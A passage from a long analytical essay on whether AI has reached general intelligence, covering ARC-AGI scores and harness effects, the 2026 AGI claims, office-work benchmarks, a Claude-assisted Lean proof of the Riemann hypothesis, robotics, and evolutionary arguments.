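The idea is sound, but the figure of 24% is less reliable than it looks. The formula doesn't work with a score of zero when p is negative, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. His table therefore gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16, when the true value is 0. (He also starts from an average of 58, one point above the published figure.) The choice of one millionth is arbitrary, and it greatly affects the result. With the ten scores above, replacing zeros with one thousandth gives a geometric mean of 31, one millionth gives 15, and one billionth gives 8.

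He cites as support that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, about 10% and 18% for two versions of the model. But percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

How much a single gap should count depends on the threshold. Some people with brain damage can't form new long-term memories but still talk, reason and do arithmetic. The geometric mean would put their general intelligence at zero, which would be absurd. Most of them couldn't hold a job, though, despite their other abilities. The ordinary average gives gaps too little weight for the typical-adult threshold and is close to useless for the labour threshold, which allows no gaps.

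### The common factor

Fourati's argument rests partly on a well-known fact about people. Those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a single number for each person, called the general factor or g. In its simplest form, the model is

x_ij = a_j + b_j g_i + e_ij

Here x_ij is person i's score on test j, a_j is the average score on that test, b_j is how strongly the test depends on the general factor, and e_ij is the part of the score that the factor doesn't explain.

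The same equation works for AI models and benchmarks. A language model that is better than its rivals at coding is usually better at mathematics and exam questions too, so one number per model can predict much of its performance across benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which a later section uses to measure trends, therefore combines many benchmarks into one score. The two models in the table above also fit the pattern, since GPT-5 matched or beat GPT-4 on every ability.

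This number may not measure the models' general intelligence, because scores can rise together for other reasons, most obviously money. A company that spends more on computing, data and training improves its model at many things at once. Similarly, rich countries have better hospitals, roads and orchestras than poor ones, even though surgery and violin playing are different abilities.

A common factor can appear even when there is no shared ability. Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated skills and each benchmark draws on a random 500 of them. A model that has learned 900 skills will beat one that has learned 600 on practically every benchmark. One factor would fit those scores almost perfectly, but it would reflect only how many skills each model had learned. Researchers can distinguish this case from a shared ability by training a model on one task and checking whether it gets better at the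 others. Practice on text and images helped Gato with one task and harmed it on another, which suggests that the truth lies somewhere between the two cases.

The human factor and the machine factor also come from very different populations. People have broadly similar brains, while the models in these comparisons are mostly large language models that companies trained for similar customers. Adding Stockfish, which plays chess extremely well but does nothing else, would weaken the pattern.

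The common factor has a more serious defect as a measure of the distance to general AI, because it describes only differences between models. If every model scores zero on long-term memory storage, the scores don't differ, so the factor can't detect the gap. A model could have the highest score on the factor and still lack an ability that every adult has.

### Learning something new: the ARC-AGI series

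François Chollet, who designed ARC-AGI, rejects adding up skills as a measure of intelligence. In 2019 he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills on unknown tasks. On this view, a program that plays a game well after millions of practice games may be less intelligent than a person who plays it moderately well after ten. *ARC-AGI-3* similarly defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

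A puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 by 30 squares. A hidden rule, such as filling in every enclosed shape, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or school knowledge, only ideas that small children have, such as that objects persist and that shapes have an inside and an outside. People take about 30 seconds to solve one of these puzzles and about five minutes to solve one from ARC-AGI-2 (2025), where the rules have several steps.

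In the first public competition, in 2020, the best of 913 teams solved about 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 test with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Over the next four years, larger language models did little to raise scores, and models that answer without reasoning first still do badly. Reasoning models, which appeared in late 2024, raised scores substantially. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

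ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of squares in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a square. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and in later levels the player must combine what they learned in earlier ones. The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration and kept 110 private, 55 of them for testing commercial models. The private games are harder and deliberately use different mechanisms.

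Scores depend on how many moves a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h moves and the AI takes a moves, the level score is (h/a)², with a small allowance for beating the baseline. An AI that takes twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%, so trying things at random scores very little. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, an AI that finishes only the first three, taking twice the baseline number of moves on each, scores 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 10%.

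The foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished every level on their first encounter with it. Candidate games had to meet this standard to qualify, and the foundation paid 486 members of the public in San Francisco to try them. The baseline for a level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. A score of 100% therefore represents a person who completes every level about as efficiently as the typical person who finished it, and few people would manage that.

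### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held the record at 7.8%. Opus 5 then raised it to 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one test and 99.9% in another on the same private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the difference comes from the harness, the software that feeds the model inputs, keeps its memory and carries out its actions.

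The Standard harness treats all companies' models alike. After each move, it discards the model's private reasoning and keeps only the notes the model wrote. The Provider Adapter lets a model use the memory features its own developer built. For Astra, the reasoning stays available from one move to the next, and the system condenses the record when it grows too long.

OpenAI found out in July how much this matters. GPT-5.6 Sol had been working out each game afresh at every move, and the harness of the time also deleted its oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. With both problems fixed, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. (Press reports set that 38.3% against Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 earned its score on the harder private games.)

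A harness can also inflate a model's score by supplying its designers' knowledge of the test. Researchers at Duke University built one for an earlier model, Opus 4.6, after studying three of the public games. It raised the model's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but on a different game the model scored 0% with or without it. Much of the improvement came from the researchers' own insight, which didn't transfer. Under Chollet's rule, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, a harness must not contain knowledge of the benchmark, but general settings available to every customer are fair.

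By that rule both of Astra's scores are legitimate, but they are useful for different purposes. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is right that 62.7% is the score to set beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% when comparing companies, and that the widely quoted comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% mixed two tests. The 99.9% score is the better measure of what the complete system can do, because human testers also remember their thinking from one move to the next, and nobody would make them forget it for the sake of fairness. With its memory intact, Astra scored 96.7% even when told not to reason at length.

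With the Provider Adapter, Astra also needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, but Astra's result contradicted this about six months later. *ARC-AGI-3* had described highly efficient adaptation that leads to paradigm-shifting innovation as still well beyond machines. Astra has shown highly efficient adaptation, at least in games of this kind, but it has not yet produced such innovation.

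Chollet's definition concerns how efficiently a system learns, but counting moves measures only the experience a system gains during the game. It leaves out Astra's training, which used vastly more text and computing than any person's education. The run that scored 99.9% was also expensive, at about $18,800 for 55 games, or some $340 per game. Human testers received about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Many of their attempts failed, so each game that people solved cost more than $13, but probably less than $340.

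Another reservation is that high scores may reflect practice on similar puzzles. Opus 5's developers had access to ARC-AGI-3's public games during development, and the model improved much less on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. There it roughly tied with two models that it had beaten easily, or had been expected to beat, on ARC-AGI-3. In one Witness game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, it scored below its predecessor. The Decoder reports Ning's view that this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same type, though his test can't show what Anthropic did. The same suspicion could apply to Astra, which is newer still. However, ARC-AGI-3's private games are designed to differ from the public ones, and a jump from 0.5% to near perfection is hard to explain by practice alone.

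ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI. It notes that the games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format, whereas the real world is open-ended. It also says it warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Mike Knoop, its co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". This is a fair reading, because Astra closed a specific gap, in the ability to work out an unfamiliar game, and we cannot tell from the result whether it would remember the game a month later.

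People and machines can get similar scores while solving the games in different ways. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played. Both people and AI agents often tested hypotheses, but people explored without a particular hypothesis more often than the agents did. The paper calls for new benchmarks that challenge familiar assumptions and require players to accumulate evidence, because well-designed harnesses have now solved the public games.

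### Has AGI arrived? The dispute of September 2026

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed people to "the AGI era". He later said that people might look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, adding, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) reads Brockman's launch remarks as a claim that a historical period has begun, not as a report that Astra passed a test. Brockman and Huang run companies that profit when customers believe AGI has arrived. That isn't evidence against their claim, but it is a reason to ask how they define AGI.

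The AGI Society noted a week after the launch that neither man gave one. It compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades, from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to converse like a person, to Nils Nilsson's employment test and Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Astra had strong results on some of the abilities these tests involve, and nobody had tested it on others. The AGI Society also warned against pooling the achievements of different systems. OpenAI had announced a proposed proof of a famous problem about the motion of fluids at almost the same time, but an unreleased model produced it, and Astra only helped formalise and check it.

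Gary Marcus rejected Huang's claim by pointing to a test that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed before Astra existed. It consists of ten very different tasks, and they agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. A system can pass despite failing two tasks completely, but it can't offset further failures by excelling at mathematics, so the rule avoids the worst faults of both the ordinary average and the geometric mean. The test's weakness is that it has only ten tasks, so the result may depend on which ones the designers picked.

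Other objections concern how Astra gets its results. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, argues that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason better. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. This is an odd standard, because Goertzel is an accomplished scientist, and a machine that can do what he does, faster, would easily clear the typical-adult threshold.

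A common reply to all such objections is that critics keep changing the standard. Once a program can do something, people stop regarding it as a sign of intelligence, which historians of the field call the AI effect. A well-known quip defines AI as whatever hasn't been done yet. After Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, critics said it had merely searched through huge numbers of moves.

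The charge that skeptics change their tests once machines pass them is sometimes unfair. Chess once seemed to require the highest human reasoning, but AlphaZero showed that a system can master it without being able to do anything else. People who then stopped treating chess as a test of general intelligence were responding to that evidence. The charge also doesn't fit Marcus and Brundage, who fixed their criteria in advance. It applies better to anyone who cites a poor score on the newest benchmark as proof that AGI is far away. ARC Prize designs each new version to expose what current systems can't do, so low scores at launch are expected, and those on ARC-AGI-3 lasted half a year.

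### Which threshold each side means

Much of the disagreement comes from mixing up the three thresholds. Agüera y Arcas, now at Google, still holds that AGI arrived with the first large language models. He treats generality as separate from the level of intelligence, so his standard is lower than all three thresholds. Hendrycks and his co-authors use "AGI" to mean something slightly above the typical-adult threshold. Marcus, one of those co-authors, has also used tests that need a body, so his objections don't all use the same threshold.

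Huang's statement can't be assigned to any threshold. If Brockman was relying on OpenAI's charter, his standard is close to the labour threshold for cognitive work, though the charter specifies "most" valuable work, not all of it. There is little evidence that Astra meets this standard. EconoTimes (2026) reports that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional work. ARC Prize's definition, any skill a human can acquire, is as broad as the strictest thresholds but doesn't cover wages.

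The physical threshold became part of the debate in November 2026. After an Anthropic mathematician announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis together with Claude, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. He named no model and offered no evidence beyond the proof, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that no robot comes close to an eight-year-old, as NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* reports. One reader replied that the teenager had also had 17 years of training. AI could help produce a proof of that importance while robots still couldn't load a dishwasher.

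*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* shows how much the verdict on current systems depends on the definition of AGI. It used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test, under five kinds of definition, the claim that these systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on levels of capability, psychological tests or learning efficiency did not, and economic definitions could not settle the claim without data on whether machines were replacing workers. The author did all the scoring himself, and Astra has since changed the evidence on learning efficiency.

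On the evidence of late 2026, the claim that AGI has arrived is a close call only at the typical-adult threshold. Astra learns unfamiliar games faster than most people and is far better at mathematics than the typical adult. But GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, and a harness that condenses old notes is not clearly equivalent to remembering. Greater intelligence in newer models doesn't settle the question. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi found more intelligent than its predecessor but in many ways less useful (*AI #197*).

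## What AI systems do in real work, science and the physical world

A model that learns unfamiliar games quickly may still do a job badly. In a test, it gets a clear problem, the material it needs and a rule for scoring the answer. At work, somebody has to decide what the problem is, find the missing file, notice that a client's request contradicts itself, and judge when the result is good enough. When people do these things for an AI system, outsiders usually can't tell how much they contributed. Companies also announce successful projects more readily than abandoned ones. Systems in use therefore provide good evidence of what people and AI can do together, but weaker evidence of what AI can do alone.

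### Office work

Two measures of office work use real jobs under controlled conditions, so they fall between a test and observation. They give very different impressions of AI.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on single pieces of work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work, covering 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. A model receives instructions and any supporting files, then produces something like a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Experts in the same occupation compare the result with a human professional's version without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they rate the AI's work at least as good as the human's.

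*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 240 whole projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11 hours. Judges compare the AI's finished project with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The score is the share of projects that pass.

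The first results from GDPval and the Remote Labor Index appeared within weeks of each other in autumn 2025. On GDPval, the best model equalled or beat professionals in 47.6% of comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, the best AI agent produced acceptable work for 2.5% of projects. OpenAI, which created GDPval, reported a GDPval score of 83% for its own GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The 2.5% Remote Labor Index score is too old to describe current models, but the first two results are still useful for comparing the measures.

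Most of the gap comes from how each measure defines success. A GDPval task already specifies what to produce and which files matter. A freelance project has many parts that must fit together, and a client may refuse it over one unreadable file or missing drawing. Suppose a project has 20 parts and an AI gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will do well when tested on single parts, but it will complete the whole project only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

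The kinds of work also differ. Many of the freelance projects involve video, sound or three-dimensional design, while GDPval consists mainly of documents and other office files. A model with uneven abilities could do well on one and badly on the other even if both used the same standard of success.

Patwardhan and colleagues also found that models did better with more context about the task. In an office, supplying that context is often a person's job. They also considered whether a model under human oversight could do the tasks faster and more cheaply than an unaided expert. An employer would value that, but supervised work does not meet the labour threshold.

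### More code, fewer extra releases

When AI speeds up one part of a job, the finished output can grow much less, as it has in software. In September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

A simple calculation shows how both figures could be right. Suppose writing code takes up a fraction f of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part k times faster while the rest takes as long as before. The number of releases a team can produce in a given time then rises by a factor of

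1 / (1 − f + f/k)

An increase of 180% means that k is 2.8. If coding was about 36% of the work, the formula gives 1.3, or 30% more releases. The other 64% might be deciding what to build, reviewing the code, testing it and talking to users. This is only an illustration, since 180% was the top of the range and some of the extra code may have been useless. But it shows why counting code or documents can greatly overstate how much of a job AI has taken over.

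### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, software can check whether the finished work is correct, so a result does not depend on an expert's opinion or a client's taste. The most striking example concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It is about the zeta function. When s is a complex number whose real part is greater than 1, this function is the sum

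ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians have a standard way to extend the Riemann zeta function to every complex number s except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the Riemann hypothesis, all its other zeros have a real part of ½.

The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Let ψ(X) be the sum of log p over all powers of primes p up to X. This sum is close to X, and the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, for some constant C and every X of at least 2,

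|ψ(X) − X| ≤ C √X (log X)²

The error therefore grows only slightly faster than the square root of X. Mathematicians had believed this for generations and had proved many other results by assuming it.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he used an internal version of the model, and Techno-Science reports that the work took about six weeks. The work began after OpenAI announced on 6 October that one of its models had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

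### What Alpöge directed and what Claude supplied

The proof descends from one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a similar problem in a simpler setting, where the task is to count the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov's method constructs a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero m times over at each one. (The polynomial (x − 3)², for example, is zero twice over at x = 3.) A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counted with these repetitions. If there are N solutions, then

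N × m ≤ D, so N ≤ D/m

A large m gives a tight limit on N. Mathematicians check the repetitions by differentiating the polynomial, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis along these lines needed a substitute for differentiation.

thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account at length. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified version of the problem, and he steered the work to the right full-scale counterpart. This led them to a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each link in the chain imitates one repetition of a zero. Claude proposed that, for the sum ψ(X), the chain should have a length of √X. Alpöge offers this as the single detail most likely to astonish other mathematicians, one of "tens" of such moments. He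 writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

He also concedes that he isn't yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that his description of them draws on a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense". Nobody else has confirmed how he and Claude divided the work, and he works for the company that sells Claude, though his account is unusually hard on himself. If it is right, a specialist chose the problem and the approach, and the model did mathematics that the specialist could not follow.

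### How software checked 17 million lines

Alpöge did not publish a conventional paper. He released about 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. (Early reports of a 250,000-page written version were wrong. He had meant the figure as a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.)

A Lean proof spells out every step, down to basic rules of logic and a few axioms. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects any that does not follow. Most of the code can be ugly or redundant without affecting the result, because the kernel checks only the logic. Alpöge himself called the code "full of garbage". Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur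 in another.

Volunteers finished the main checks within about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies four things. (Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics written in Lean.)

1. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is the correct one. Experts in Lean and in number theory had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles without errors, and dozens of people obtained the same exported proof from it.
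3. The code proves that statement and no other. The volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the statement, and two independent tools matched it to Alpöge's theorem.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers accepted it.

The third check rules out mislabelled proofs, whether deliberate or accidental. Lean's kernel would accept a valid proof of something trivial under the name "Riemann hypothesis". The fourth check addresses possible errors in Lean itself, because two of the checkers have been mathematically proved not to accept a false argument. Those guarantees assume standard set theory, as nearly all mathematics does.

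In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT reports that he compiled all 175,187 files and found that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The exported proof filled about 62 gigabytes. One independent kernel checked it in 28 minutes, and another in just over three. Five files exceeded a checker's default time limit but passed when he raised it. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, but others can repeat them without it. Techno-Science reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo did so and found no errors.

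Sutherland's checks also cover a broader theorem, which extends the hypothesis to a family called Dirichlet L-functions. Some headlines called this the generalised Riemann hypothesis, but that name can also cover many other functions. Alpöge only expects the method to work for those.

### Understanding and recognition

The proof is almost certainly correct, but no person fully understands it. Brian Conrad, a mathematician, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. (Conrad's former student Alessandro Masullo has an unfinished 940-page proof, written without AI.) The number theorist Persiflage (2026) disagrees in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, and thinks that Conrad's view comes from a time when a proof couldn't exist unless its author understood it. Persiflage argues that Alpöge had found something valuable, that throwing it away would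 have helped nobody, and that the work on RH can now begin.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further than Conrad. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and that it must give them insight. By that definition, Alpöge and Claude have not produced a proof. The definition captures much of what mathematicians want from their work, but whether or not we call the result a proof, Claude helped establish a truth after people had failed to do so for 167 years.

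People may understand the proof fairly soon. Luke Sernau and collaborators have rewritten it in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of its original length. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that this version has passed several independent kernel checks and that readable explanations are beginning to appear.

Official recognition will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, but its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize. These issues concern credit and procedure and give no reason to doubt the theorem.

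### What one proof shows about generality

Some mathematicians draw broad conclusions about AI from the proof. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember it as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. According to NTV's *Levent Alpöge 1 milyon dolarlık ödülü alabilecek mi?* (2026), Bridson told the BBC that, in terms of raw intellectual power, these systems can do anything people can.

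Bridson's conclusion doesn't follow from the proof, because a task such as chess can be very hard for people without requiring every ability they have. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models could solve the toughest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. A wedding planner has to deal with relatives who change their minds, and has no program to confirm that the seating plan is valid.

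The comparison with chess also has limits, because AlphaZero searched for moves in a game whose rules people had programmed, while Claude had to combine ideas from several parts of mathematics. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* quotes the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating as calling the result "several orders of magnitude more shocking" than the quasi-Riemann proof. Researchers who studied that earlier proof had found many familiar ideas in it, but at first glance Keating thought the new one was completely different. The proof is therefore strong evidence against the claim that language models can only repeat what people have already worked out.

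Mathematics suits AI training unusually well, because a program can check the answers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, has argued that the same methods should make AI very good at anything with a definite test. This is plausible for much of programming and chip design, but much less clear for management, teaching or diplomacy, where the results of a decision may take years to appear and people disagree about whether they were good.

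An 83-page physics paper from the same week proposes a quantum theory of gravity. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, worked on it with GPT-6 Astra. According to VentureBeat, the paper remains unverified and contested. It may be right, but physicists have no equivalent of Lean that can decide whether such a theory describes nature, so checking it could take years, compared with the day it took to establish that the Riemann proof was valid.

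Even in mathematics, people still have to make some judgements that the checker cannot. On 23 November, Anthropic released another proof, about the difficulty of certain calculations. According to the accompanying paper, whether the Lean statements matched the informal claims "was judged only by AI readers". By contrast, people had settled the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before the proof existed.

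A single success also doesn't show how many attempts failed. Nobody has published a list of the famous problems Claude tried and failed to solve, or the cost of the successful attempt. NTV reports that observers estimate AI companies have spent tens of millions of dollars on computing for prestigious mathematical problems. That is a low price for resolving the Riemann hypothesis, but far too high for ordinary office work.

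### Robots and driverless cars

Physical work has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, and a robot that fails a thousand times to carry a glass will break many glasses. Robots are nevertheless common in factories. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in operation in 2024. Most of them are narrow systems that repeat a set movement at a fixed station, on a line arranged so that each part arrives in the same position.

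Humanoid robots are meant to work in places built for people. The American company Figure ran its robots in a BMW factory in South Carolina for 11 months in 2025 and says they loaded more than 90,000 pieces of sheet metal. This gave the company useful experience with a real production line, but the robots did only one job.

A home is harder because every kitchen is different and nobody rearranges it for the robot. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a household humanoid priced at $20,000. Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried it and did not see it do any chore by itself. A person wearing a headset controlled it remotely, and it still took about five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher. Since a person was doing the planning, the delay came from the robot's hands, speed and controls, and a more intelligent model would not have been enough to fix it.

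Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carries paying passengers in several American cities in cars with nobody in the driver's seat. In 2024 the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars with those for human drivers. They found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury. Waymo co-wrote the study, but liability claims come from outside the company, so they are harder for it to skew than its own count of errors.

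These cars still get help from people. Waymo told a US senator in early 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. The assistants respond to requests that cars send in confusing situations, while the cars continue to steer themselves. One person can support many cars on a normal day, but during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many cars stopped at dead traffic lights and sent confirmation requests at the same time. The requests created a backlog, cars blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended its service.

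A human driver knows roughly what to do at a dead traffic light without asking for help. Waymo's record is good evidence that a machine can drive more safely than people in areas the company has prepared. It is much weaker evidence of general ability, because the system does only one task and Waymo chooses where it operates.

### Which threshold the record supports

Judging by actual use as of late 2026, AI systems meet the typical-adult threshold at most, and only for cognitive work that somebody has set up well. On such work, they often do far better than a typical adult, who could not draft a competent legal memo or help prove the Riemann hypothesis. Their reliability over long, messy projects is still in doubt.

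The evidence does not show that AI systems have reached the labour threshold. People still choose the problem, supply the context, check the result and take responsibility for it, and employers have to pay them to do so. The gap is wider when physical work is included. No machine on sale can do the ordinary range of household chores unaided, and the robots that are worth their cost mostly do one job each.

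Businesses can be slow to adopt AI for reasons unrelated to its ability, so adoption is a poor measure of what it can do. A hospital may need a regulator's approval before it uses a system that already works. A law firm may have nobody to hold responsible if the system makes a mistake, and a factory may have to replace equipment that would last another ten years. Adoption can also lag because the best systems aren't for sale. The version of Claude that worked on the Riemann hypothesis was internal to Anthropic, so no other company could have been using it. Failed trials are better evidence that AI lacks an ability. If an AI company supplies its best model to a buyer who wants it to succeed, and people still have to finish the job, the model probably can't do that job yet.

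## Theoretical arguments for and against reaching general intelligence

How well AI systems perform today can't settle whether machines will ever match humans in every area, so people have also argued from more general facts, such as how evolution produced brains, how long researchers have been working on AI, and how hard it is to learn from examples. A sound argument that general AI is impossible would settle the forecast, but an argument that it is possible wouldn't show that it is likely by 2076, since it could still take a thousand years.

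### What evolution suggests

The simplest argument that general AI is possible is that the brain, a physical system, already produces general intelligence, and no known law of physics prevents a machine from doing the same. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human understanding relies on physical processes no computer can simulate, but few neuroscientists accept his account.

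Evolution seems to show that general intelligence can't be too hard to build. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that since evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, human engineers can probably do the same before long. The roboticist Hans Moravec drew a comparison with flight, because birds, bats and insects showed long before people built aeroplanes that heavy things could fly.

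*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines the claim that because evolution produced human intelligence, engineers will do the same "before long". One argument for that timing is that engineers can plan, so they will outdo a blind process. But this confidence needs its own evidence. If engineers can solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution to solve, the appeal to evolution adds nothing.

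Another way is to rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the animals alive at any one time have about 10²⁵ neurons, roughly a tenth of them in insects. A very simple model of a neuron uses about 1,000 arithmetic operations for each second of its life. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, a computer would need to perform

10²⁵ neurons × 10³ operations × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations per second

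Other neuron models give a published range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10¹⁶, and a century of improvement at the rate of that time would add only about 15 zeros. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation needed by skipping the parts of evolution unrelated to intelligence, such as the long contest between immune systems and parasites. Shulman and Bostrom say the reduction could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). That range is too wide for the calculation to support any date.

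### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Both arguments assume that evolution found intelligence without extraordinary luck. Our existence may not help us tell whether that is true. Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produced a species as intelligent as ours, every civilisation would still find that evolution had produced it, just as it would if intelligence arose on most planets with life. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

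Philosophers disagree about whether this selection effect removes all the evidence that our own evolution might provide about how easily intelligence evolves. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of all observers of some kind, such as evolved intelligent beings. All of them come from planets where evolution succeeded, so the fact that we evolved is no evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence favours theories on which many observers exist. If intelligence is easy to evolve, there should be vastly more observers like us, so this assumption makes easy evolution about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times more probable relative to evolution that depends on rare luck. Someone who reasons this way should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't that hard to evolve, even with very strong evidence to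 the contrary. Many people would take that as a reason to distrust the assumption.

Facts that our own existence doesn't guarantee are better evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses still evolved memory and tool use separately from us, and so did crows. We would exist whether or not octopuses were clever, so their cleverness is evidence that evolution can get from primitive nervous systems to fairly complex minds without extraordinary luck. It doesn't show the same for the later step to human intelligence, which evolved only once, or for whatever these animals inherited from the worm.

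The timing of our arrival helps too. Suppose that intelligence requires n hard steps in a fixed order, each so unlikely that it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of finishing all of them within a time t is then proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that do finish within their habitable period T, the share that finish by time t is

(t/T)ⁿ

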